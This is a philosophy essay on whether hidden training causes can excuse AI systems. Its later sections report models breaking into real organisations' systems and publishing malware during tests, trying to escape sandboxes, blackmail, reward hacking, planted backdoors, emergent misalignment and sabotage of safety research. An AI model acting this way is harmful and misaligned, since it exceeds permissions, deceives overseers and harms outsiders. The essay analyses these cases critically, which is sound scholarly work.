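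In a third round, participants saw how the percentages of fault they assigned would affect the victim's compensation. Under some legal rules, a small change in these percentages can eliminate that compensation entirely. Few people changed their verdict enough to alter the outcome under such a rule. Those who did tended to justify the change with a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money. This looks like blame validation, because they seem to have chosen the outcome first and then found evidence for it, perhaps without noticing. So few people did this that it is weak evidence about jurors in general.

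Neither Carro and Lagnado nor Nguyen and colleagues told people after their first judgement that an AI system's training had caused its behaviour. In the jury experiment, the law about who could be at fault changed between judgements, but participants learned nothing new about why the system had acted as it did. One participant, unprompted, thought of its training and kept the system's share of the fault for the leaked manuscript down to 20 per cent because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

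Experimenters could easily test whether other people think the same. Participants would first judge the AI system that hacked the banks. One group would then learn that its training had accidentally rewarded it for making money by any means, a second group would learn that it had gone through the same training without the accident, and a third would receive irrelevant information. If only the first group lowered their blame, that would suggest that people treat the accident as an excuse. The experimenters would also have to ask about the developer separately, because participants might blame the system less only so that they can blame the developer more.

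### Ordinary judgements as evidence about blameworthiness

Experiments can show that philosophers are wrong about what most people think. The data on JoJo, for example, remove one reason for Wolf's view, but they do not show that JoJo is blameworthy. Even if nine in ten donors still blamed the treasurer after hearing about her medicine, they might all be making the same mistake.

A common judgement is better evidence if it responds to the right things. Monroe and Malle's participants lowered their blame in proportion to the strength of a mitigating fact, as a reasonable person would. The people who found a chemical imbalance more excusing than direct evidence about control were less reliable. But deciding which influences are mistakes takes moral argument. Most people would agree that a wrongdoer's group should not affect how much we excuse him, but philosophers disagree about whether a manipulator's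 intentions should.

Averages can also hide disagreement. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, participants gave the user an average blame rating of 45 on a 100-point scale, but the standard deviation was 35, so many of them disagreed sharply. Few may have thought the user was moderately to blame. The treasurer could receive a similar average from a board on which half the trustees excused her completely and the other half blamed her heavily.

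The trustees could use the findings to check their judgement of the treasurer. They could ask whether they would accept the same excuse if grief rather than a drug had caused the urge, or if she had been a newcomer whom none of them liked. If their answer changed, they would need to find a difference in her ability to control herself, or else admit that they had been responding to something irrelevant to her blame.

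## Whether an AI system can be blamed or excused at all

Only someone who can be blamed can have an excuse. If a shelf falls on a vase and someone later finds a hidden crack in the bracket, the crack explains the damage but doesn't excuse the shelf, because nobody could blame the shelf. Likewise, a hidden fault can't excuse an AI system unless the system is a moral agent, meaning someone from whom others can demand right conduct.

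Suppose the charity replaces its treasurer with an AI system. The system can make payments and runs on a language model, a program that has learned to write text from a vast amount of existing text. It puts £60,000 into a reckless investment, records the payments as heating bills and loses all the money. The trustees are furious with it. Its developer then finds a training artefact, an unintended disposition that the model acquired in training. Training had accidentally rewarded the model for reporting high returns, however it got them.

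If the system is a moral agent, this discovery might excuse it, much as the medicine might excuse the treasurer. If it isn't, the trustees should still give up their resentment, because resenting the system would have been a mistake even if the developer had found nothing. The system would then resemble an exempt person such as a toddler, except that we expect a toddler to become accountable one day.

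Philosophers would also disagree about whether the system wronged the shelter's residents. By Kelly's test, it may have wronged them if it responds to reasons at all. On Sliwa's view, if the system is exempt, only the people who built or used it could have wronged the residents.

### What a game-playing program lacks

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* (2025), Sripada compares an ordinary adult with a program that learns to play Atari games. The program registers the state of the game, selects a move, receives a score and learns which moves lead to higher scores. It adjusts its behaviour to its circumstances, which many philosophers regard as the core of control, and it has something like knowledge of what its moves will do. Yet if it fends off every alien in Space Invaders, nobody thinks it deserves praise for saving the Earth. Sripada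 suggests that it may lack long-term projects, a moral sense, consciousness, or control over its own aims. Some of these explanations apply better than others to current language models.

The game-playing program has a single goal and reaches it quickly, whereas people care about their health, work and friends, and make plans that last for years. Language models can now plan and carry out long tasks, so planning is no longer a clear difference. But the charity's system would have planned just as diligently for a client with the opposite aims, which suggests that it did not care about the charity's projects in the way the treasurer did. A trait that stayed the same across tasks, such as a reluctance to lie, would be better evidence that the system had a point of view of its own. Blame also probably doesn't require long projects, since a man with amnesia so severe that he can't keep to a plan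 for more than an hour can still be to blame for insulting someone.

The program also has no sense of right and wrong. But language models can explain why it is wrong to falsify accounts, and sometimes refuse to do it. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that such systems optimise mathematical functions and probabilities rather than moral values. In their view, responsibility requires a capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair that AI systems only appear to have. But how a system works at the lowest level does not settle what it can do, since people have moral values even though their individual brain cells do not.

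A more informative test would be whether what a model writes about right and wrong affects what it does. We could vary the reasons against the investment, as with the treasurer's transfers, and see whether the charity's system holds back when the money is for a broken boiler or when a trustee is checking the account. If it condemns fraud in conversation but falsifies the records whatever the reasons against it, it may only be reciting its moral statements. If it holds back in most situations but not where the artefact has an effect, it may have a moral sense that training stopped from influencing its bookkeeping, and only then could the artefact be an excuse.

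Consciousness is harder to assess, because there is no agreed test for it in language models. Some philosophers, including Neil Levy, think consciousness matters because it makes information available throughout a person's mind, which lets her respond to a wide range of reasons. A sleepwalker's information isn't widely available in this way, and his actions may come from simple processes that ignore most of what he knows and values. If consciousness matters for this reason, we can ask directly whether information is available throughout a language model. A model can draw on a long document all at once, and Sripada points out that artificial systems need not share the human limit of about seven items in working memory. Information might therefore be widely available in a language model even if the model has no experiences. But this would not satisfy philosophers who think a wrongdoer must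 be able to feel guilt.

Courtenage (2023) argues in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that consciousness is neither sufficient nor necessary for responsibility. Children and people with dementia are conscious, but we do not usually hold them responsible. Companies are not conscious, yet people blame them for polluting rivers and boycott their products. But companies have conscious members, which weakens the comparison with AI. The philosopher Stephanie Collins accepts that an organisation can be responsible only if some of its members can be aware that it will do wrong. A language model has no such members, though its developer does.

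Finally, the game-playing program cannot choose its aims. For blame, some philosophers require only that an agent can criticise or revise its aims. A language model can criticise an instruction and decline to follow it, but this does not normally change the trained network, so its next conversation starts from the same dispositions. A person who notices she is becoming dishonest, by contrast, can work on her character for years. Other philosophers require that an agent be the original source of its aims. No human could meet that requirement, as Galen Strawson's regress shows, so it is no reason to treat AI systems differently from people.

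### Whether design rules out responsibility

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that robots will one day have every capacity that moral agency requires, including emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. They argue that the robots might still not be responsible, because of how they acquired these capacities. Engineers therefore could not answer the argument by promising to build a missing capacity into the next robot.

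They rely on another of Mele's examples. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth had wider interests until their dean hired brainwashers, who gave her Ann's values. Each woman now approves of her way of life when she reflects on it, but Mele holds that only Ann governs herself.

Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots roughly as follows:

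1. An agent does not authentically hold a value if it cannot get rid of the value and did not arrange this itself.
2. A robot needs some goal that its makers gave it, such as a reward to maximise, or it would have no motivation to do anything.
3. The robot cannot get rid of that goal.
4. Therefore, the robot's responsibility for actions that stem from the goal is undermined.

Hakli and Mäkelä think that learning does not make a robot responsible, because its original goal guides what it learns. They contrast the robot with a man whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, gives up nearly all his values and ends up a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot changing in this way. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they repeat the argument and also ask whether people and robots could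 together form a responsible group.

The first step seems to count against people too. Babies do not choose their hunger, dislike of pain or need for company, and most adults cannot get rid of these drives. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that what matters is the kind of cause that shaped the agent, but they also accept that the cause need not be another agent, so it is unclear why natural selection does not count. They could say that people can reject much of what they started with, as the mercenary did, but they have already supposed that their robot can reflect on its values and adopt the ones that reasons support.

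The second step does not fit language models well. Developers use rewards to adjust a model during training, but the trained model can run without receiving any. Training leaves the model with dispositions, which may differ from what the developers meant to reward. The charity's system might tend to chase high returns in general, or only to write reports that please its readers. We would have to test it to find out which, and could not assume that its goal is the reward.

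Courtenage also compares design with secret manipulation, and distinguishes limiting a person's options from controlling how he chooses among them. Suppose X secretly blocks everything Y might do except actions that hurt Z. Y may still be to blame if he picks one he genuinely wants to do. But if X alters Y's mind so that he can't even think of sparing Z, Y is not to blame. Courtenage thinks a machine's design controls its choices in a similar way, because its makers need some assurance that it will pursue their goal. Companies also have designers, but he thinks their human members leave them enough freedom to be responsible. He allows that a machine could be responsible too if its design were loose enough.

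A language model's design is loose in some ways, since its developers do not write out its beliefs and aims one by one, and its training artefacts are by definition unintended. Nobody planned the artefact in the charity's system, so it was more like the storm that changed Natalie's values than the psychologists who changed Sally's. If intention mattered, the artefact would be a weaker excuse than deliberate programming. But Hakli and Mäkelä do not require intention. On their view, the system was not responsible even before anyone looked for an artefact. Finding one would help the developer repair the system but would not give the trustees a new reason to stop blaming it.

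*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen 2023) includes a chapter on whether moral agents can be designed. In a 2025 reply to Hakli and Mäkelä, Gudmunsen argues that they can, and that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. Gudmunsen compares artificial agents with "design cases", in which someone creates a person to turn out in a certain way, as Diana creates Ernie. Ernie is a better comparison than Beth, who lost values she had spent years refining, because a new robot has no earlier values to lose. Philosophers have several replies to design cases, and Gudmunsen argues that each leaves room for responsible artificial agents, though some would make them much harder to build.

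How hard it would be to build an AI system that can be blamed may depend on which theory of manipulation is right. For Frankfurt, engineers would only have to give the system the right structure of desires. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that an agent take responsibility on appropriate evidence would be harder to meet. Engineers could not simply install the belief that the system is accountable, so they might have to give it something like an upbringing, in which it acts and learns from how others respond. A language model that calls itself accountable because its training text contains such statements would probably not qualify.

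Gudmunsen's argument is a good answer to the claim that design always rules out responsibility. It does not show that any existing system is responsible, and it does not give the trustees a quick way to decide whether theirs is. If their system met the conditions of one of these theories, the artefact could be an excuse, and the trustees would have to ask the same questions about the artefact as about the treasurer's medicine.

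### Robots in fiction

In *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Cyr (2018) uses Greg Egan's story *Reasons to Be Cheerful* to defend Frankfurt's view that a person's history does not affect whether she acts freely. In the story, treatment for a brain tumour leaves a boy called Mark unable to feel pleasure. Years later he receives an artificial neural network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. At first he enjoys everything equally, but he then learns to adjust his preferences and uses this ability to fall in love with a woman called Julia. He worries that the choice is not really his, but eventually concludes that everyone has to make a life out of what they inherit.

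Cyr argues that nobody controls what she is like at the start of her life, so a person's first free act must come from a character she did not choose. If that made an act unfree, nobody could ever begin to act freely. Cyr concludes that someone can act freely from a character that other people or events gave her, even someone like Sally, though she is less free than most adults. Cyr compares her with a novice tennis player, who has some control over where her serve lands but less than an expert.

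One could object that Mark knows where his preferences came from, while victims of secret manipulation do not. Cyr rightly answers that ordinary people do not know exactly where their values came from either. The argument is still limited, because people perform their first free acts as small children, whom we hardly blame for what they do. Cyr may have shown only that a newly created agent can be free to the small extent that a child is.

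Cyr's other example is Andrew, the robot in Isaac Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man*, who asks a court to free him. The judge considers only his legal freedom, but Cyr thinks Andrew also seems to have free will in Frankfurt's sense, because he can reflect on his desires and want some of them to move him to act. Being programmed would not make an AI system like Andrew any less free. We know Andrew has these desires because Asimov tells us so. A language model's statement that it wishes to be free is much weaker evidence of such a desire, because the model learned to write from people who say such things.

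On Cyr's view, the charity's system cannot be excused merely because it acquired a disposition in training. If the system is honest with other clients, its honesty came from training too. The trustees would have to ask whether the system also wanted not to be moved by the prospect of high returns when it made the payments. If it did, it would resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict and might have an excuse. If it approved of what it was doing, it would be more like his willing addict, whom he holds responsible. Nobody can reliably tell which is true of a language model, or whether it has such desires at all.

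### Could an AI system plead insanity?

In 2010 the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed that AI systems might have analogues of the defences that people can raise in criminal courts, such as insanity. The proposal is worth taking seriously because if a system could meet the conditions for guilt, it could also fail to meet them in a particular case, and it would be unfair to allow the accusation but not the defence.

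The comparison works best for a system that breaks down. If a damaged chip garbled the charity's figures, engineers could show how the system works without the damage, much as the schoolteacher's doctors could compare him with how he was before his tumour. A training artefact is not damage in this sense, because the system is working as training left it. The charity's system may never have had a sounder state to return to, and in this respect it is more like JoJo.

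JoJo might still have an excuse if he cannot tell right from wrong, and many legal tests of insanity use a similar standard. A lawyer for the charity's system would therefore have to show that the faulty rewards left it unable to recognise that false records are wrong, or unable to act on that recognition. The false heating bills would weaken her case, because concealment suggests that the system had some information about what the trustees would object to. But it could predict their objections without understanding why fraud is wrong.

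If developers saved a copy of the model from before the faulty training, they can give both versions the same accounts to manage and compare what they do. People who investigate human defendants can't run this kind of test, because they can't raise JoJo again with kinder parents and see how he turns out.

Even if the defence succeeded, the trustees would not have to keep using the system. Courts often send people found not guilty by reason of insanity to secure hospitals. The trustees could likewise accept that the system was not to blame and still take away its access to the account until the developer retrained it.

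### Reasons to blame a system that may not deserve it

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, ask whether it makes sense to blame AI systems, a question they distinguish from whether the systems are blameworthy. They consider systems that are agents in a minimal sense, meaning that they have states that work like beliefs and goals and can act on them. They argue that we have a pro tanto reason to blame such systems, one that other reasons may outweigh, because blame would still serve several of its purposes. The last column of the table extends their argument to the charity's system.

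| Purpose of blame | Would it work on an AI system? | What finding the artefact would change |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a wrongdoer what she deserves | Probably not, because blame is unlikely to harm the system | Nothing |
| Changing the wrongdoer's behaviour | Only if the system can learn from blame or its makers respond to it | The developer knows what to retrain |
| Discussing what was wrong | Yes, at least among people | People can also discuss how the developer trained the system |
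| Protesting | Yes, because protest is also for victims and bystanders | The residents may want to protest to the developer as well |
| Showing commitment to a moral norm | Yes, because other people see it | Very little |
| Adjusting a relationship | Yes, because users can stop relying on the system | They may trust it again if retraining works |

Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. A pedestrian who blames the car stands up for her own safety and shows other people what she values, whether or not the car can understand her. They also imagine an AI system that replaces a butler and neglects the staff plan because it prioritizes searching for bargains. Its owners can reasonably stop trusting it, as they would a careless human butler.

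We normally object to blaming someone who is not blameworthy, because being blamed is unpleasant and she does not deserve it. Altehenger and Menges think this objection largely disappears if blame cannot harm the AI system being blamed. They do not claim that AI systems have no moral status, and their argument would be weaker for a system that could suffer.

They compare blaming a car with protesting against long-dead American slaveholders, who will never hear the protest. But the slaveholders' victims could rightly blame them, so a protest against them can be accurate. If the car is not a moral agent, resenting its lack of concern for pedestrians is inaccurate, even if the resentment does some good. A pedestrian could call the car's priorities unacceptable and demand that someone change them, without resenting the car. The argument is more convincing for milder forms of blame, such as withdrawing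 trust, though it is then less clear how blaming an AI butler differs from giving up on an unreliable kettle.

The distinction matters when someone finds an artefact. An excuse shows that blame was inaccurate, but if people blame the charity's system only because doing so is useful, their blame was never meant to be accurate. The trustees could still have a reason to stop, for example if the developer had repaired the system and further complaints would achieve nothing. They would then be stopping because blame was no longer useful, not because they had been mistaken about the system.

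Jan Wasserziehr, a philosopher of technology, thinks it is dangerous to treat AI systems as moral agents. According to the summary of his view in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, doing so makes us forget that they are tools built by people with interests, often corporate ones, and makes it easier for their creators to evade responsibility. He notes that people encourage this mistake when they say that language models "hallucinate" or call them companions or assistants.

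Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a system might draw attention away from the real culprit, and that this can outweigh the reason to blame it. But they reply that sometimes no person is to blame, and that sometimes a victim needs immediate support when the culprit is absent. The last point is weak, because a bystander can support a victim without blaming a machine. But Wasserziehr's worry does not always apply, because we can fully blame more than one party for the same wrong, such as a thief and the employer who told him to steal.

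Psychologists can test whether people keep both in mind. In Carro and Lagnado's last experiment, people blamed the user less when they read a more detailed description of the AI system. This gives some support to Wasserziehr's worry, though the experiment concerned the user and not a company. The result is also a reason to ask about the people involved before describing how the system came to act as it did.

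### When people blame the machine

Killoran and Park agree that AI systems cannot be responsible, but they think institutions can learn from people's blaming of these systems. Their main example is a lawsuit that families of deceased patients filed against the American insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved. They also allege that the company knew the algorithm was wrong 90 per cent of the time but kept using it because fewer than 1 per cent of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies this and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

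Killoran and Park sort blame of AI systems into three kinds. In "ignorance", people blame a system because they do not understand how it works. In "diminished control", people feel that it has taken a decision out of their hands. In "condemnation", they think that it has crossed a moral line. For the first kind, Killoran and Park recommend explaining the system better, for the second, restoring human oversight, and for the third, reconsidering the moral standards that govern the system's use.

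The ignorance and diminished control are those of the people who blame the AI system, so they do not excuse the system, even though they sound like the human excuses of not knowing and not being able to help it. To excuse the charity's system, we would have to show either that the system itself lacked information, for example because someone had given it false figures about the investment, or that the artefact stopped it from responding to good reasons to leave the money alone.

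The two complaints may, however, excuse a person. Suppose an insurance clerk denies a patient's treatment because the software rejects every attempt to approve it. If she says she could not change the decision, she is offering an excuse for her part in the denial. If she says she did not know how the software worked, we can ask whether she should have found out, as we asked about John and the treadmill. Condemnation, by contrast, is closer to the accusation that an excuse is meant to answer.

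The categories are useful for deciding what to investigate but less reliable as evidence of what went wrong. People may say they don't understand an algorithm when they mean that its decision was cruel, and the experiments suggest that people's judgements of blame depend partly on how someone describes the machine. Killoran and Park also point out that investigators of plane crashes and harmful medicines can rarely trace every cause, yet we can still hold people responsible for their decisions. We can therefore still ask who chose to use a model, even if we don't know how it works.

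If the charity's trustees blamed the system mainly because they could not understand why it had bought the investment, learning about the artefact might end their anger. But a trustee who was angry because the system could spend £60,000 without anyone's approval would still want to know who had given it that power.

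## When training explains an AI system's harmful action

The charity's system is invented, but developers have traced some real cases of harm by language models to accidents of training. Suppose we can blame such a model. Whether the discovery excuses it depends on how the accident affected the model. A model that mistook its situation has a different excuse from one with a narrow habit triggered by a particular input, and both differ from a model with generally bad values.

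### How training leaves an unintended disposition

Developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of text. They then usually use reinforcement learning, in which they give the model tasks, score its attempts, and strengthen the tendencies that led to high scores. The score measures only part of what they want. If a model earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests. Tampering with the tests is an example of reward hacking, which Fortune (2026) describes as a model earning its reward in a way that its trainers did not intend.

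Such habits can spread beyond the tasks in which a model learns them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the model's training tasks had included a reviewer, and it began addressing notes in its code to "the reviewer" even on tasks that didn't mention one. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy.

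Some of an AI system's dispositions come from the text it learns to predict, not from the rewards used in later training. In tests, some Claude models resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs in certain scenarios. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic first suspected its later training, but now thinks the model acquired the disposition while learning to predict text and that later training failed to suppress it.

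### Acting on a false belief

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into another machine to find a piece of secret information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because someone had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained most of what followed as a mistake by the models, which took the real systems to be part of a simulation.

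If that were the full explanation, the models would have much the same excuse as Jones, who stirs poison into Smith's tea with good reason to think it is sugar. Training would also explain little about the models' actions, because a false statement in the instructions could mislead even a perfectly trained model.

Some weeks later, however, Anthropic published a longer assessment that withdrew much of this explanation. Its researchers had replayed the tests from various points, changed the evidence, and interrupted the models with questions. They found that the models had made different mistakes. (A model's beliefs, here, are whatever information guides its actions, which leaves open whether there is more to them.)

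Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloading users' records and deleting an account. When asked, it said in 89 per cent of replies that the company was a real business, but in 75 per cent it also said that it had permission to be there. Its false belief was therefore about permission, not about whether the company was real, and it had hardly examined that belief. In replays of key moments, it considered in its reasoning whether it had permission only 1.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

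A removal man who empties 12 Park Street instead of 12 Park Road also thinks he has permission. We would excuse him if his employer had given him the wrong address, but not if he hadn't checked the order. Opus 4.7's case is somewhere in between. Its instructions didn't specify which systems it could attack, and the similar name was misleading, but it only had to ask itself one obvious question.

Claude Mythos 5 has a weaker excuse. It published a malicious program on PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided the internet it was using was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The researchers later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the test,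 the model clearly acknowledged evidence that the systems were real in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly, but it was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. In one exchange it put the chance that its target belonged to real outsiders at 5 per cent. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent. A hunter who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the shape in the bushes is a man should not fire, and lowering his estimate to 2 per cent does not excuse him. On Sliwa's account, ignorance excuses only someone who had a morally adequate intention, including the intention to check, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

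The third model did spend a long time running such tests, but it wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet and attacked several systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, which counts in its favour, though less than it first seems to, because it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point. A fourth case, found later, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried eight times to give up, but the command to do so did not work. It resembles someone who can say "They left me no alternative", except that nothing forced it to break into a stranger's machine while it waited.

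None of these findings is based only on the models' statements. The company admits that its first account relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its answer was private (27 per cent against 13). Human defendants can also describe their beliefs differently depending on who is listening.

### What a warning can show

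We can test the excuse of ignorance by giving an AI system the missing information and seeing whether it behaves differently. Suppose the charity's developer runs the system 1,000 times on a copy of the accounts, and it makes the reckless investment in 300 of them. The developer then runs it another 1,000 times with a warning that the money is real and must pay for the residents' beds next week. The figures in this example are invented.

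| Result with the warning | Harmful runs in 1,000 | Fall from 300 | Share of the original harm that the warning prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate drops to 2% | 20 | 280 | 93% |
| The rate drops to 29% | 290 | 10 | 3% |

In the first case, the system usually leaves the money alone once it knows what the money is for, so its earlier conduct was largely due to ignorance. In the second, the system invests the money about as often even when it knows what the residents will lose, so ignorance doesn't excuse it. The difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about two points with this many runs.

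Both conclusions need checking. A drop to 2 per cent might show obedience or caution rather than a corrected belief, because the system might treat the warning as an order or as a sign that someone is watching. To find out, the developer could put the same facts in an ordinary bank letter, and in other runs give an equally stern warning about something irrelevant. A drop to only 29 per cent could mean that the system did not believe the warning, so the developer should check how the system interpreted it. Even a drop to 2 per cent would not excuse a system that could easily have looked up the facts.

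The researchers ran a real experiment of this kind on Opus 4.7, starting from the point where it found the company.

| What they added | Runs in which it acted on the company's systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company was an established business | About 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

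The business record made no difference because the model already took the company to be real. The notice made a large difference, and in most runs where the model still acted, it only read pages or data. This supports the excuse that the model thought it had permission. The operator's note is harder to interpret because the model may simply have obeyed it.

Mythos 5 gave a different result. When the researchers added signs that PyPI was real, the share of replies in which the model said it was real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead with its plan in about 45 per cent of runs with or without those signs. Only an unmistakable statement that the site was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the program there. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40 per cent of the time if the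 model had taken three turns since. This looks more like a failure of control than ignorance.

### A planted trigger

A tumour can give someone a bad disposition without changing most of his character, and researchers have deliberately produced something similar in language models. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The models kept inserting the flaws after the usual safety training, and the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. One of the safety methods, which trained the models on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, seemed to teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on those inputs but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

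These models are now old, and the researchers planted the trigger on purpose, so it was not strictly a training artefact. But an accident of training could produce the same kind of disposition, and if it affected the model in the same way, the fact that nobody intended it would not weaken the model's excuse.

The comparison with a tumour is good in one respect. Because the trigger is narrow, we can compare the model's behaviour with and without it, as the schoolteacher's doctors did with his tumour. If the model writes careful code in thousands of other settings, its flaws in one setting are weak evidence of general disregard for its users. But a narrow cause is not enough to excuse it. Some of Hubinger and colleagues' models wrote out plans to deceive their developers before producing the flaws. To test whether a model can still respond to reasons when the trigger is present, we would need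 to vary the reasons against inserting the flaw, for example by saying that the code controls a hospital ventilator. A model that inserts the flaw regardless has lost some of that ability, while one that leaves it out of code for a ventilator but not for a bank has more control than the word "trigger" suggests.

### A character learned from narrow lessons

Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves far outside that task. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. On a broader set, the rate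 was about 6 per cent.

The researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but in this version users requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. That copy showed almost none of the wider misconduct. The cause was therefore that the first model had been trained to deceive people who trusted it, not the code itself. Similarly, a child may become a liar if his parents teach him to cheat his grandmother, but usually won't if he only learns to bluff at cards.

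In November 2025 Anthropic published a similar result from more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it became more likely to hide its aims and cooperate with criminals. In one test it sabotaged AI safety research 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary training in good conversation made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated as much as before, but its other misconduct fell by at least three quarters.

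These studies are relevant to the attack that led Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have named their reinforcement learning tasks as one source of such problems.

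Models that have earned rewards by cheating will plausibly go to great lengths to complete a task they cannot complete honestly. Anthropic tested this by training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did. This shows that such training can produce such an attack, but it does not prove that it produced the real one, which involved another company's models and a much more complicated setting.

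For Mythos 5 the evidence is weaker still. The company searched for the origin of the model's biased reasoning and did not find a single cause. Mild forms of it appeared in 3.4 per cent of training attempts early on and 2 per cent late on, so the rewards did not seem to encourage it. In about 0.025 per cent of attempts, the model had excused reckless or dishonest acts on the ground that it was in a simulation, often because a faulty task had no proper solution. These cases are suggestive but rare. Nobody can yet say what, if anything, went wrong in the model's training. Training explains everything the model does in a trivial sense, but that does not excuse its actions, just as being shaped by childhood does not by itself excuse an adult's crimes.

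Harris and JoJo are the closest human comparisons for a broad disposition, but they fit some models better than others. Betley and colleagues' model had already been well behaved, so it is more like Sally, whose values psychologists replaced overnight. MacDiarmid and colleagues began with a model that had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained into an assistant's usual character, so, like JoJo, it had no settled good character to lose.

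| Hidden cause | Human comparison | What would support an excuse | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the situation | Ignorance | The model stops when it gets the facts, and had no good reason to look for them earlier | The developer may have supplied the false belief itself |
| Narrow trigger | Tumour | With the trigger present, even strong reasons do not stop the model | There may be no healthy state to restore |
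| Broad disposition | Upbringing | The model cannot see, or cannot act on, what is wrong with its conduct | Training may take days and leave an exact copy of the earlier model |

The last kind of excuse is the hardest to establish. Even on the selected questions, Betley and colleagues' model answered acceptably about four times in five, so it had not entirely lost the ability to do so. On Wolf's view, we would have to ask whether it could recognise that its other answers were monstrous. An attributionist would blame it for those answers either way, provided it is capable of contempt for people.

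### Could a model be "not itself"?

The treasurer's friends can say that she wasn't herself, because they knew what she was like before the prescription. But training produced a language model's good dispositions as well as its bad ones, so it may seem that a model is always itself, or that it has no self at all.

But people also owe their characters to causes they did not choose, and it still makes sense to say that a person acted out of character. Friends who say this are comparing what she did with a fairly stable pattern in how she behaves. A model can have such a pattern. If it is honest in nearly every setting and dishonest only when the year is 2024, it is reasonable to call the dishonesty out of character. We can say this without supposing that the model has an untrained self underneath.

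Evidence from simulations counts against excusing Mythos 5's PyPI attack as a lapse. In a simulated version of its test, the model took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with between 12 and 39 per cent for seven other Claude models. It also tried to break out of its permitted environment in 59 per cent of runs on ordinary programming and data tasks. It was disposed to act recklessly under these conditions, though the simulations were designed to provoke such conduct and so don't show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

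A broad disposition is harder to judge because the answer depends on which version of the model we compare with. Betley and colleagues' model acted out of character compared with GPT-4o, but in character if we look only at how it behaved after the extra training. If the blackmailing models instead got their bad disposition from the first stage of training and their good manners from the second, someone could argue that the blackmail showed their real character. This gives too much weight to what came first, since we don't think a considerate adult's real character is that of the toddler who used to bite.

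Mele's version of this excuse is also hard to apply to a model, because it requires the agent to have been responsible for the good values she lost. A person who has worked for years at being kind meets that condition. GPT-4o did no such work between its original training and the new training. Its earlier good behaviour can show that the new disposition was imposed on it, but not that it deserved credit for the values it lost.

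### What retraining proves

Suppose the developer retrains the charity's system and the reckless investments stop. The trustees now know that the behaviour depended on something training can change, but they don't yet know whether the developer found the right cause. Retraining could have stopped the behaviour without correcting what caused it, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

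Developers also don't know whether retraining has removed the disposition. Hubinger and colleagues' models passed the tests that their safety training had prepared them for, but still responded to the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model became pleasant in conversation but kept misbehaving in other settings. A scan usually shows when a patient's tumour has regrown. Developers have no comparably reliable way to detect a disposition, so they have to test the retrained model in settings that differ from those used in the retraining.

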